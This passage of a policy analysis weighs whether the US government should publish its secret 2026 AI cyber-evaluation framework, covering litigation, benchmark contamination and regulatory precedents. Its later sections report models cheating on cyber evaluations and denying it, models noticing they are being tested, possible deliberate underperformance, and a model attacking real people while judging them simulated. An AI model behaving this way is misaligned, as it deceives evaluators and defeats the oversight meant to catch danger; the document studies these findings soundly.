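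Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exclusion stands unless the full court intervenes. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the government had to win only one of the two cases to create risks for contractors that rely on Anthropic's models.

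Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling gives the Pentagon leverage over any developer that sells to it. The ruling does not let the Pentagon delay a public release. The ban applies to using the product in performing federal contracts, although contractors may find it simpler to stop using it altogether.

### Does Congress have to authorise this clearly?

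Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that this doctrine, together with other principles of administrative law, would require Congress to pass a new statute before developers could be made to get government clearance to train or release a model. As long as the 2026 review is voluntary in practice, the government can answer that it claims no power that would need such authority. The objection becomes serious if officials use export controls to make developers wait for approval.

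The Supreme Court ruled six to three in February 2026 that an emergency powers law did not authorise the president's tariffs. The case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, was the Court's most recent major test of a president's economic powers. The result helps anyone challenging a broad claim of power under a national-security statute, but the majority did not agree on the reasons. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson refused to join the Chief Justice's reasoning based on the major questions doctrine, according to *A Small Step Towards Restoring the Separation of Powers* (Griffith and Perez-Polanco, 2026). In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign policy.

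The government could make the same argument about export controls. It could add that Congress plainly gave Commerce power over exports and that a letter to one company does not raise a major question. A challenger would reply that the power to turn off any hosted model worldwide does. A court might not need to settle this. In *The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange*, Vladeck defends Justice Kagan's approach, which looks closely at a statute's particular verbs and objects. A court applying that approach to the June letter would return to whether using a model is an "export" or a "release".

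Courts once accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which gave judges the final say over what such statutes mean (Alicea, 2026, *A Look At Loper Bright's Uneven Effect On Immigration Law*). The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore could not win a case about hosted models merely by showing that its reading of "export" was reasonable.

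The government can point out that *Loper Bright* interpreted section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, and that section 4821 removes export controls from that section. A challenger could respond that judges have a duty to interpret the law whether or not that Act applies. Even if the court interprets the law independently, the company could still lose. The D.C. Circuit, for example, relied on what it saw as the plain meaning of "manipulate", and the government won.

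### When is a licence a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts are especially suspicious of them. Courts have allowed some licensing schemes that affect speech, such as those for films and parades, but have insisted on clear standards, prompt decisions and quick access to a judge. If releasing a model counts as speech, an approval requirement for releases would have to meet similar conditions.

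Courts have not settled whether publishing model weights counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the export licence he needed to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that his source code was speech, but the litigation left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people write with it, but not its weights. They expect courts to permit approval regulation if it has proper procedures. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds the status of weights unclear but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

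The free-speech objection is stronger for open-weight models, because releasing one means publishing its weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. With a closed model such as Fable 5, the government can say that it is regulating a commercial service with dangerous functions. If a court still treated access to the model as speech, the June letter would be hard to defend, because it contained no published standard or expiry date and gave customers no way to seek restored access.

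### Why a voluntary scheme is hard to challenge

A court normally needs an official decision to review and someone with a reason to contest it. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, the government published no order that a judge could set aside. OpenAI had little reason to sue, because it had agreed to the limit and wanted permission for a wider launch. A customer or competitor could have tried to sue, but the government would have replied that OpenAI made the decision.

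Courts sometimes treat an official "request" as an unlawful threat, particularly when officials use it to suppress speech. Proving the threat requires evidence of what the officials said, but the developer is usually the only outsider who knows and may prefer not to disclose it.

The designation cases went differently because the Pentagon had used a formal power. In the California case, it had to hand over the record behind its decision, and Judge Lin could see that the government's entire rationale was in one short memorandum. If the reasoning behind OpenAI's launch limit was equally thin, no comparable process would have revealed it.

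Officials can also turn a formal order back into a private arrangement. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic after the company accepted security commitments, and Legion then no longer had a reason to sue. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticised the private negotiation for leaving the next company without clear guidance. It recommended legislation, which would also bind later administrations.

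The legal form of a restriction affects who can check the executive. A company that receives a supply-chain designation can demand reasons in court, while one that receives an export letter has fewer arguments to make there. If a company agrees to a government request, oversight falls mostly to Congress and to people who seek the records under FOIA, since neither has to show that the government forced the company to act.

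## What are the arguments for publishing the criteria?

Critics of the secrecy around the 2026 framework make five main arguments for publishing it. Each one requires different parts of the framework to be public.

| Argument | Central claim | Parts that would have to be public |
|---|---|---|
| Fair notice | A firm cannot follow a rule it has not seen | Scope threshold, at least in outline; pass or concern criteria; procedure and deadlines; legal authority |
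| Scientific checking | Outsiders can find errors in a test only if they know what it claims to measure | Description of what is measured; pass or concern criteria; test conditions; some results |
| Protection against favouritism | Published rules make it visible when officials treat like cases differently | Scope threshold; pass or concern criteria; who takes part and who gets early access; results |
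| Public trust | A secret approval tells users nothing about what anyone checked | Description of what is measured; who runs the tests; results |
| Predictability | Customers need to know what could end their access to a model | Pass or concern criteria; procedure and deadlines; legal authority |

None of the arguments requires the government to publish the test items.

### Who is asking for disclosure

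On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, both on the free-market right, signed alongside the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, with which they rarely agree about regulation. The signatories accepted that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but they asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

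These groups want disclosure for different reasons. R Street and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that did not sign the letter, see published rules as a limit on what officials can demand. R Street's Adam Thierer told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. Cato argued that informal reviews are worse than formal licensing because they are so hard to trace or dispute.

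The Center for American Progress wants more regulation, possibly including clear presidential power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants open rules because it does not trust any president to hold that power unchecked. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

People can evidently want disclosure whether they favour strict tests or none. Their agreement is weaker evidence that disclosure would be safe, because these groups have not seen the framework and would not be held responsible if publication helped someone carry out a cyberattack.

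Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, sued for the records on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes a narrow request for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. The group also filed sworn declarations from an investor, the head of a software firm, a publisher and a California state senator.

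The declarations are the most detailed public accounts of harm from the secrecy, but they all come from the plaintiff's side of a lawsuit, which needed to convince a judge that disclosure was urgent. Three of the four witnesses summarise the events of the summer in almost identical words, which suggests a shared draft. All four say that nobody in the case paid them. None estimates how much money was lost.

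### Fair notice

People can obey a rule only if they can find out what it requires. A developer preparing a release would need to know whether its model is covered, which results would worry officials and how long the review could take. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under the Bush administration, told The Daily Signal that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

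Firms that the White House did not invite in August are worse off than those it did, because the invited firms at least heard the rules. Semafor reported industry concern that other firms may stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them. Companies that work with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit one, according to Nolan. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complained that the White House was giving some competitors the rules and making the others guess.

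State lawmakers have a related problem. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026) describes a California bill, SB 813, that would set up a voluntary system for outside organisations to verify AI models. Legislators had to decide whether the bill should incorporate, complement or depart from the federal standards, but none of them was allowed to read those standards. Becker added that federal officials have reportedly claimed that federal law may override state AI laws, so California could unknowingly pass a law that conflicts with the federal standards.

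Although the scheme is voluntary, the export controls on Anthropic gave developers reason to doubt that they can safely ignore the government's requests. Cato pointed out that the industry could not reasonably have expected officials to use export controls in this way. This doubt weakens the reply the administration would probably make, which is that nobody can break the rules of a voluntary scheme, that a developer who is unsure can ask the government whether its model is covered, and that most small firms will never build one that is.

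Sending the framework privately to developers would give enough notice to companies the government already knows about, but officials can't list in advance every company that will train a frontier model, and private copies would not help state legislators. Fair notice is therefore a strong reason to publish the procedure, the deadlines and the legal authority, along with an outline of which models are covered and which results would cause concern. It is a weaker reason to publish the exact threshold, because a developer can get an answer about its own model without knowing the cutoff score.

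### Checking the tests

Benchmarks often fail to measure what their makers intend, so a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined this problem, known as low construct validity, in 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that key concepts were often poorly defined.

Outsiders can check this in several ways. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two ideas from measurement theory to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability should give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities should give different results. To apply either idea to a government's cyber benchmark, a researcher would need a description of the benchmark and the scores of several models, but not the questions. Repeating the test would require more information. *Towards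 Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that other researchers can replicate an evaluation only if its methods are open.

Suppose that all 60 simulated ports in the invented Harbour-60 benchmark ran the same outdated control program. A model that took over 22 of them might be good at attacking that program but poor at attacking ports in general. A port engineer could notice this problem from a careful description of the benchmark, without seeing any test items. Similarly, readers of UK AISI's Zero Energy result can already account for the router error that helped the models, because the institute disclosed it.

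The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, applies this concern to Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the order has the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, when different people should do these jobs. Both steps are secret, so no outside expert can examine the standard or how the director applies it. The person best placed to notice a mistake in the standard is therefore the one who set it.

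Such a mistake could delay harmless models if the test was too easy, or miss a dangerous one if it measured the wrong skill. Liu also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies.

The order spreads the work among more agencies and officials than Liu's objection implies, but they are all part of the government. The developer would have the strongest motive to find a mistake, but it has no right to see the assessment.

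Research on poor benchmarks shows that specialists often define their own tests badly. A defender of the order could reply that this research comes from academic conferences and that the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost any outside reviewer. The point about expertise is fair, and the research does not show that the NSA has made any particular mistake. But a second group of specialists could still catch errors that the first group missed.

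Liu's main remedy is to have federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards, without making the test public, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from the developers and already have secure facilities, so Liu considers the extra time and cost manageable. The case against combining the two jobs therefore holds even if officials are right to keep the benchmark secret. Cleared reviewers could also find a wrong answer in a test item, which no published description would reveal. Publication would add a larger and more varied group of critics. Merve Hickok noted in Tech Policy Press that drug approvals and vehicle safety reviews involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that independent experts can eventually examine.

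### Protection against favouritism

If the rules and decisions are public, anyone can compare two similar cases and ask why officials treated them differently. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of what secrecy could hide. An administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps because the president or his family had invested in the rival.

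The closest real comparison comes from June. Rothrock, the chief executive of Legion LegalTech, swore that the capability that led to Fable 5's suspension reportedly remained available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Mythos 5 then returned first to about 100 organisations on an unpublished list. Legion was not on it, and Rothrock does not know why. He wrote that outsiders could not tell this sequence from arbitrary action, but he accepted that the withheld records might show that officials applied fair criteria to everyone.

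Officials may have had a good reason to treat the models differently, such as believing that the same jailbreak was more dangerous in a stronger model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written just after the shutdown, supports government oversight of dangerous models but finds it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. If the government had published a concern criterion before the dispute, readers could have compared the official explanation with it. Publication would also protect honest officials, who could show that they had followed the criterion.

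*Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how withholding the criteria harms journalism. Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, the nonprofit outlet that published Hickok's article. Its reporters cannot compare officials' statements with the framework's text or say which companies take part, and people who know the contents are expected to keep them confidential. Hendrix wants to investigate whether access has favoured government insiders or benefactors. He does not claim that it has, but says journalists currently have no way to find out.

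The lack of evidence of favouritism means little while the records are closed, though the administration could cite it in its defence. The administration could also argue that an inspector general or a congressional committee could look for favouritism in private. That could work, but only if the auditors were independent and saw every decision.

To expose unequal treatment, outsiders would need to know the rules, who received early access and how officials judged each model. Companies may want to keep some details about access and judgments confidential. The rules would also have to be precise. The leaked definition of a covered model is so loose that it could justify including or excluding almost any strong model. The risk of favouritism is a good reason for disclosure, but addressing it would require more than the coalition requested in its letter, which did not ask for results.

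### Public trust

In the Cato article *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that an evaluation should provide a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If the government hides the criteria, the evaluators and the reasoning, people outside the process have to trust the White House and the companies.

Londoño also argues that openness would help businesses that build AI models into their products. When a model fails, the business needs to know whether it made a mistake itself or the model had a flaw that the tests should have caught, and it can't learn this from an approval alone. Londoño accepts that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

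The order deals only with cyber capabilities, and the government never promised users a safety certificate, but officials have made this unclear. When the Commerce Secretary wrote of approving Fable 5, a reader could easily have assumed that the government had checked the model for every serious danger. A short published description of each review's scope would prevent that misunderstanding without exposing any test item.

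There is little evidence that secrecy has reduced public trust. CBS News reported a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure appropriate uses of AI. But the question was about policy in general, so the result does not show whether publishing the framework would change anyone's mind. Publication could reduce trust if the tests turned out to be weak, though that loss of trust would be justified. As a prediction about public opinion, this is the least certain of the five arguments. But an approval that does not say what was tested gives users no reason to rely on a model.

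### Predictability for customers and allies

Many of the people affected by a shutdown never submit a model for review. Rothrock learned of the June directive when Fable 5 stopped working while he was using it. Two of Legion's engineers were also using the model, and he had four large projects under way. He described the eighteen days without it as a compounding competitive injury. If Legion had already launched a product that depended on Fable 5, the directive would have taken that product offline for lawyers with court deadlines.

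Legion tunes its software to each model, so changing models sets development back by weeks. Rothrock has since had to consider moving some of his few engineers to building backups that use several suppliers and models run on the company's own hardware. He cannot tell whether this would be prudent or wasteful, because that depends on rules he cannot read. His other developers are in Canada, and he does not know whether a future restriction on foreign nationals would exclude them.

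In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, Chavez (2026) gives an investor's argument for publishing the criteria. He is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco firm that creates and funds start-ups, many of which depend on frontier models. He says investors have no way to price the risk that such a model could disappear on about ninety minutes' notice. He built earlier companies under demanding privacy laws and found that published rules could create business for firms whose products helped others comply. In his view, secret rules favour established companies, since a start-up has no government-relations department to find out what the rules are.

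Chavez's own plans suggest that the secrecy does not stop all investment. He told the court that his firm was about to finance two new AI companies and form a third. The secrecy may still have made those decisions harder or more expensive.

Foreign customers face a similar uncertainty. Axios reported that American allies outside the process would have to guess how the administration planned to carry it out. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign sales, a concern that five senators also raised in August. That is plausible, but a customer might choose a Chinese model for its price or its downloadable weights. None of these sources shows how many customers have switched because of the secrecy.

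If the rule were public, customers would know what kind of event could cause a sudden shutdown and could decide how much to spend on a backup. Officials can reply that no rule could anticipate every jailbreak and that they may need to act within hours, but a public rule could still allow a sudden shutdown. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the alternative to public criteria as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what wins approval.

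Publishing the 2026 framework would give customers only part of what they need, because officials restricted Fable 5 under export controls, which are a separate power. To reduce the risk that Rothrock and Chavez describe, the government would also have to say how serious a jailbreak must be before it uses those controls, which law it would rely on, and how customers could ask for access to be restored.

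## What are the arguments for keeping the criteria secret?

A government can defend secret evaluation criteria on five grounds: security, test validity, commercial confidence, flexibility and candour. The White House has raised three of them, mainly in a letter to an organisation that was suing it. It does not appear to have made the argument with the most research behind it, that a published test may stop measuring anything useful once models have learned it.

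### What the White House has said

When officials finished the framework in August, they gave no real reason for withholding it. An official told Axios that the White House would not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, but did not explain why. Fortune (2026) could not tell whether officials were protecting national security or wanted to avoid comments from outside researchers. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* attributes to the White House the argument that security tests could contain classified information, but quotes no official making it.

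ONCD gave a fuller statement on 30 October, when it replied to Protect Democracy's request on behalf of itself and three other agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and on an exemption that protects internal advice to withhold the seven-page framework. Another 28 records, mostly emails, were used to tell AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. ONCD treated these as commercially confidential too, because the names came from confidential customer lists.

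The government has therefore defended secrecy on grounds of security, commercial confidence and candour. According to Bot Mutiny, it did not mention test validity or flexibility. The letter is weak evidence of what officials were thinking in August, since lawyers in a records case usually claim every exemption they can. Its national security claim is also hard to reconcile with the August remark, which treated the framework as unclassified, because that exemption covers only classified information. Officials may have classified the text later, or the August official may have spoken imprecisely.

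### Security

Some test items contain dangerous information. Evaluators testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon need hard questions, correct answers and a marking guide that separates working methods from failing ones. Publishing a cyber test based on an unpatched flaw in real software would reveal that flaw to every reader.

Even harmless-looking test items could show what an intelligence agency knows. The NSA might build a task around a technique it has seen foreign hackers use, or one it uses itself. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order's secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The threshold could also reveal weaknesses. If officials start to worry once a model can take over a port from one office computer,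 an adversary may conclude that many American ports could not withstand such an attack.

Semafor's *View*, a column that partly defends the White House, suggests that the real use of the review is to let the government know early what is coming. It describes such knowledge of offensive and defensive cyber capabilities as "something you'd want to keep private anyway". Officials who are unsure also have a reason to wait, because they can publish a document later but can't take it back.

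Critics mostly accept that test items should be secret but dispute how much else should be. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that security review before release is reasonable but proposes dividing it into public and classified parts, as export rules do. For decades, the government has published export thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a processor, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, a public screen would tell developers whether they face a review, and the tests used in that review would be classified.

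The comparison with encryption works better for a screen based on computing power than for one based on cyber ability, because a cutoff on a secret hacking test might reveal something about what American intelligence knows, while the length of an encryption key reveals little. Officials could still publish an outline of the abilities that concern them. UK AISI and CAISI have both publicly described models' cyber abilities, including how far the models got, without giving attackers a usable method.

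Officials have also withheld information with no obvious security value. According to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, the White House told CAISI to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Analysts told the newspaper that a civilian agency could share its findings with outside researchers, but that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies had more control. Some of the secrecy may therefore come from the habits of the agencies in charge, regardless of what a particular document contains.

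### Test validity

A benchmark measures what a model can do only if the model was not trained on the answers. Test items can enter training data by accident, which is called contamination, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the internet. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts that explain solutions, and training exercises that resemble the test. Some developers also add test items deliberately to raise their scores. Deleting exact copies does not solve the problem, since a model can also learn from a paraphrase.

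An early experiment measured the effect by creating a new version of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that developers had long used to compare models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k, and compared models' scores on the two sets. Accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, and models that could more readily reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing, so their scores largely reflected real mathematical ability.

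Two studies from autumn 2026 reach different conclusions about how much contamination affects rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) first calibrated its method on 74 models with a known history. Most had deliberately been trained on test items, while a control group had trained only on legitimate practice material. The study then applied the method to 47 publicly released models and found that contamination raised most models' scores by similar amounts and seldom changed their order.

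In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported worse contamination across 20 benchmarks. Some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for those items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. The newer study looked at recent releases, which may explain part of the difference. The September study also calibrated its method on versions of Llama 2, which is small and old by current standards, so the method may miss contamination in a frontier model.

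The September result is less reassuring for a government than it sounds, because if every model gains five points, the ranking stays the same but more models cross a fixed threshold. Tests also become less informative with age and exposure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once a benchmark is partly contaminated, most of the useful information comes from the few hard items that models have not yet seen.

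Publication could spoil a test even for a model that never trained on it, because the model could look up the answers during the test. UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 cyber test runs each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Their methods included looking up answers online, and they often didn't admit to cheating when the testers asked.

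These findings strongly support keeping test items private, but they come mostly from tests on which developers want high scores. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings unwelcome attention. If a model had accidentally learned the 60 simulated ports in the invented Harbour-60 benchmark, it might seize control of 40 of them and alarm officials while being unable to attack any other port. A developer trying to avoid review would want its model to do badly on those ports. Knowing the items could help the developer arrange this, but research on contaminated mathematics and coding tests does not show how often it would happen. The evidence applies more directly to tests of safeguards, on which developers want high scores. Car makers have tuned vehicles to known emissions tests because they wanted to pass.

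Keeping test questions secret does not prevent every kind of gaming. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model there in private and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many uncertain scores exaggerates a model's ability even if the model has never seen the questions. Limiting the number of attempts would help, and a government would lose nothing by publishing that limit.

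Publishing a description of a test is much less risky than publishing its items. A developer who knows that Harbour-60 measures attacks on port networks could train a model to attack ports in general. The model's score would then rise because its ability had risen, which is what the test should detect. The usual compromise is to publish the description and some sample tasks but keep the scored items secret.

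### What secrecy protects if models recognise tests

Keeping test items secret does not stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. In December 2026 UK AISI published a review of how far monitors can catch misbehaving models, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. The technical paper behind the review, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

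The 96 per cent figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, not how often it was sure or whether it acted differently as a result. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring changes in behaviour. The company used tools that read a model's internal states and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

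Secret test items keep a high score meaningful even when a model recognises that it is being tested, because solving a hard task it has never encountered demonstrates the ability. They do much less for a low score, because the model might deliberately underperform. This is a problem for a government, since a low score is the result that would lead it to approve the model.

Whether a model recognises a test matters more when the test measures how it chooses to behave, such as whether it attacks systems outside its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in July in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a UK AISI test. Both in the incident and in simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour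 in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

One argument for secrecy is that detailed public descriptions of tests, especially transcripts, may enter training data and help later models recognise similar tests. The size of this effect is uncertain, but it is a reason to leave some details of the test conditions out of public descriptions. It is not a reason to hide the deadlines or the law behind a review, because knowing these would not help a model recognise a test.

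### Commercial confidence

A developer that submits an unreleased model trusts the government with a valuable secret. Rivals could learn from a leak what the model can do and when it will launch, and thieves could use details of how it is stored. Cooper and colleagues advised companies that the order's confidentiality and intellectual property protections would be critical for developers who want to prevent wider disclosure of their models. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that stops trusting officials can refuse to take part, and the government then loses early access to the model.

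The same reasoning applies to the names of trusted partners. The list of organisations that receive a model early reveals some of the developer's customers, whom a competitor could approach. It could also help attackers find organisations that hold a powerful model with weaker safeguards than the public version.

These are good reasons to protect information that belongs to companies, but the government wrote the framework. ONCD seems to have recognised the difference, because Bot Mutiny lists commercial confidentiality as a ground for withholding the partner emails but not the framework. Officials could publish the rules for choosing partners and keep the names private. An independent auditor would then have to check the names for favouritism.

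Publishing the rules also seems unlikely to drive companies away. The Hindustan Times article reported that OpenAI had called for more resources and responsibilities for CAISI, which was known for publishing its assessments. Companies may feel differently about the release of their test results, especially bad ones, but the groups that wrote to Trump in September did not ask for those results.

### Flexibility

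AI cyber abilities changed so quickly in 2026 that a detailed rule could have become outdated within months. A threshold set in April at completing The Last Ones, UK AISI's weakly defended network, would have covered several more models by July. If officials had to propose every change, take comments and wait for it to take effect, they might always be regulating the previous generation of models.

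A fixed public threshold also encourages developers to build models that stay just below it. Vague wording lets officials respond to dangers that the criteria don't list. Once companies have planned around a published rule, they may lobby or sue to keep it, even when it no longer makes sense.

Most of this is an argument against formal rulemaking, which publication does not require. An agency can post dated guidance online and replace it the next month. The framework is only seven pages long, so officials could revise and repost it in a day. De Mooy's proposed screen is meant to evolve in this way. A published framework could also let officials act outside its usual criteria in an emergency, provided they explained their reasons afterwards.

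Semafor's column argues more candidly that the science of AI safety is so young that the government has no secret method, and "there isn't a ball to hide yet". If so, publishing the criteria might embarrass officials, but outside experts could help them improve a weak framework. Secrecy does make it easier for officials to change their minds unnoticed. A developer that has spent months preparing a model for release has reason to object to that.

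### Candour

Officials need to be able to disagree before they decide. An analyst may think that a model is dangerous even though it scored below the threshold, or that a superior is overreacting to one jailbreak. If every email might appear in a newspaper, the analyst may stay silent or raise the point only in conversation. Lawyers may also hold back, though their advice is most useful when they are frank about the weaknesses of their client's position.

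American law gives agencies a privilege to protect such discussions. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for access to records, accepts that purpose but argues that agencies routinely use the privilege to hide embarrassing information. Its examples include a decades-old CIA history of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The foundation also points out that agencies may choose to release records that the privilege lets them withhold.

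Candour is a good reason to protect drafts, emails and legal advice, but a poor reason to withhold a finished framework, which companies are supposed to follow and which need not reveal who argued for what. Deliberation and final policy can be mixed in one record, as the Protect Democracy case shows. When the group asked for the legal authority behind the framework, ONCD pointed to a draft executive order from May that included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and withheld the whole draft. The discussion may deserve protection, but the government could name the laws it relies on in a new document.

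### Which parts the arguments cover

The five arguments for secrecy apply very unevenly to the eight parts of a framework. Three apply to the test items, but only one applies to the procedure and only one to the legal authority.

| Part | Arguments that apply | What they can justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | Security, test validity, flexibility | The exact score on a secret test, but not an outline of which models the review covers |
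| Description of what is measured | Security, test validity | Details that would expose an intelligence technique or help models recognise the test |
| Test items | Security, test validity; commercial confidence if a company wrote them | Nearly all items that officials still use |
| Pass or concern criteria | Security, test validity, flexibility | Exact cutoffs in some cases, but not the kinds of result that cause concern |
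| Procedure and deadlines | Flexibility | Very little, since officials can revise a published procedure |
| Who takes part and who gets early access | Security, commercial confidence | Some names, but not the rules for choosing partners |
| Results | Security, commercial confidence, candour | Unrepaired flaws, product secrets and evaluators' internal debates |
| Legal authority | Candour | Drafts and legal advice, but not the names of the laws |

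The 2026 framework probably contains few or no test items. It is only seven pages long, and sources told Axios that it includes definitions, storage requirements and access rules. It may also contain a classified passage about the threshold, which officials could black out. ONCD maintained that it could not release any part of the document.

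## What happened when other regulators published or hid their tests?

Regulators outside AI have long had to decide how much of a test to publish. The Federal Reserve withheld the models behind its bank stress tests for years, then agreed to publish them. American officials published every detail of their car emissions test, and Volkswagen cheated on it. A US surveillance court kept its interpretation of a public law secret until a leak exposed it in 2013.

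### How a stress test sets a bank's capital requirement

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, checks every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It looks mainly at capital, the money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Fed measures capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

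Each test starts from a hypothetical recession. In the Federal Reserve's (2026) scenario for the 2026 test, unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), 21 models combine the scenario with data from each bank. Some estimate losses on loans or trading, and others estimate income and expenses. Together they project the bank's capital ratio over nine quarters.

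The Fed then converts the projection into a requirement called the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the bank's starting ratio minus its lowest projected ratio, plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent (staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress*).

Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12 per cent and falls to 9.4 per cent in its worst quarter, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6 per cent. Its buffer is 12 − 9.4 + 0.6 = 3.2 per cent, on top of the 4.5 per cent minimum. If its capital drops below the total of 7.7 per cent, it faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. A slightly more pessimistic loan model can therefore cost a large bank billions of dollars.

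### Why the Fed withheld its models

The Fed published which banks it tested, the recession scenario, the buffer formula and each bank's results, but not the full models. Without them, a bank couldn't calculate its own result from the scenario.

In the Federal Register (2019), the Fed agreed to publish more, including some important equations and the losses its models projected on portfolios of made-up loans, which worked like sample questions. It still refused to release everything, because banks might change their businesses in ways that improved their test results without reducing their risks. If the models underestimated losses on one type of loan, many banks might buy that type, and a single shock could hurt them all. The Fed also worried about a "model monoculture", in which banks would copy its models, stop building their own, and all overlook the same dangers.

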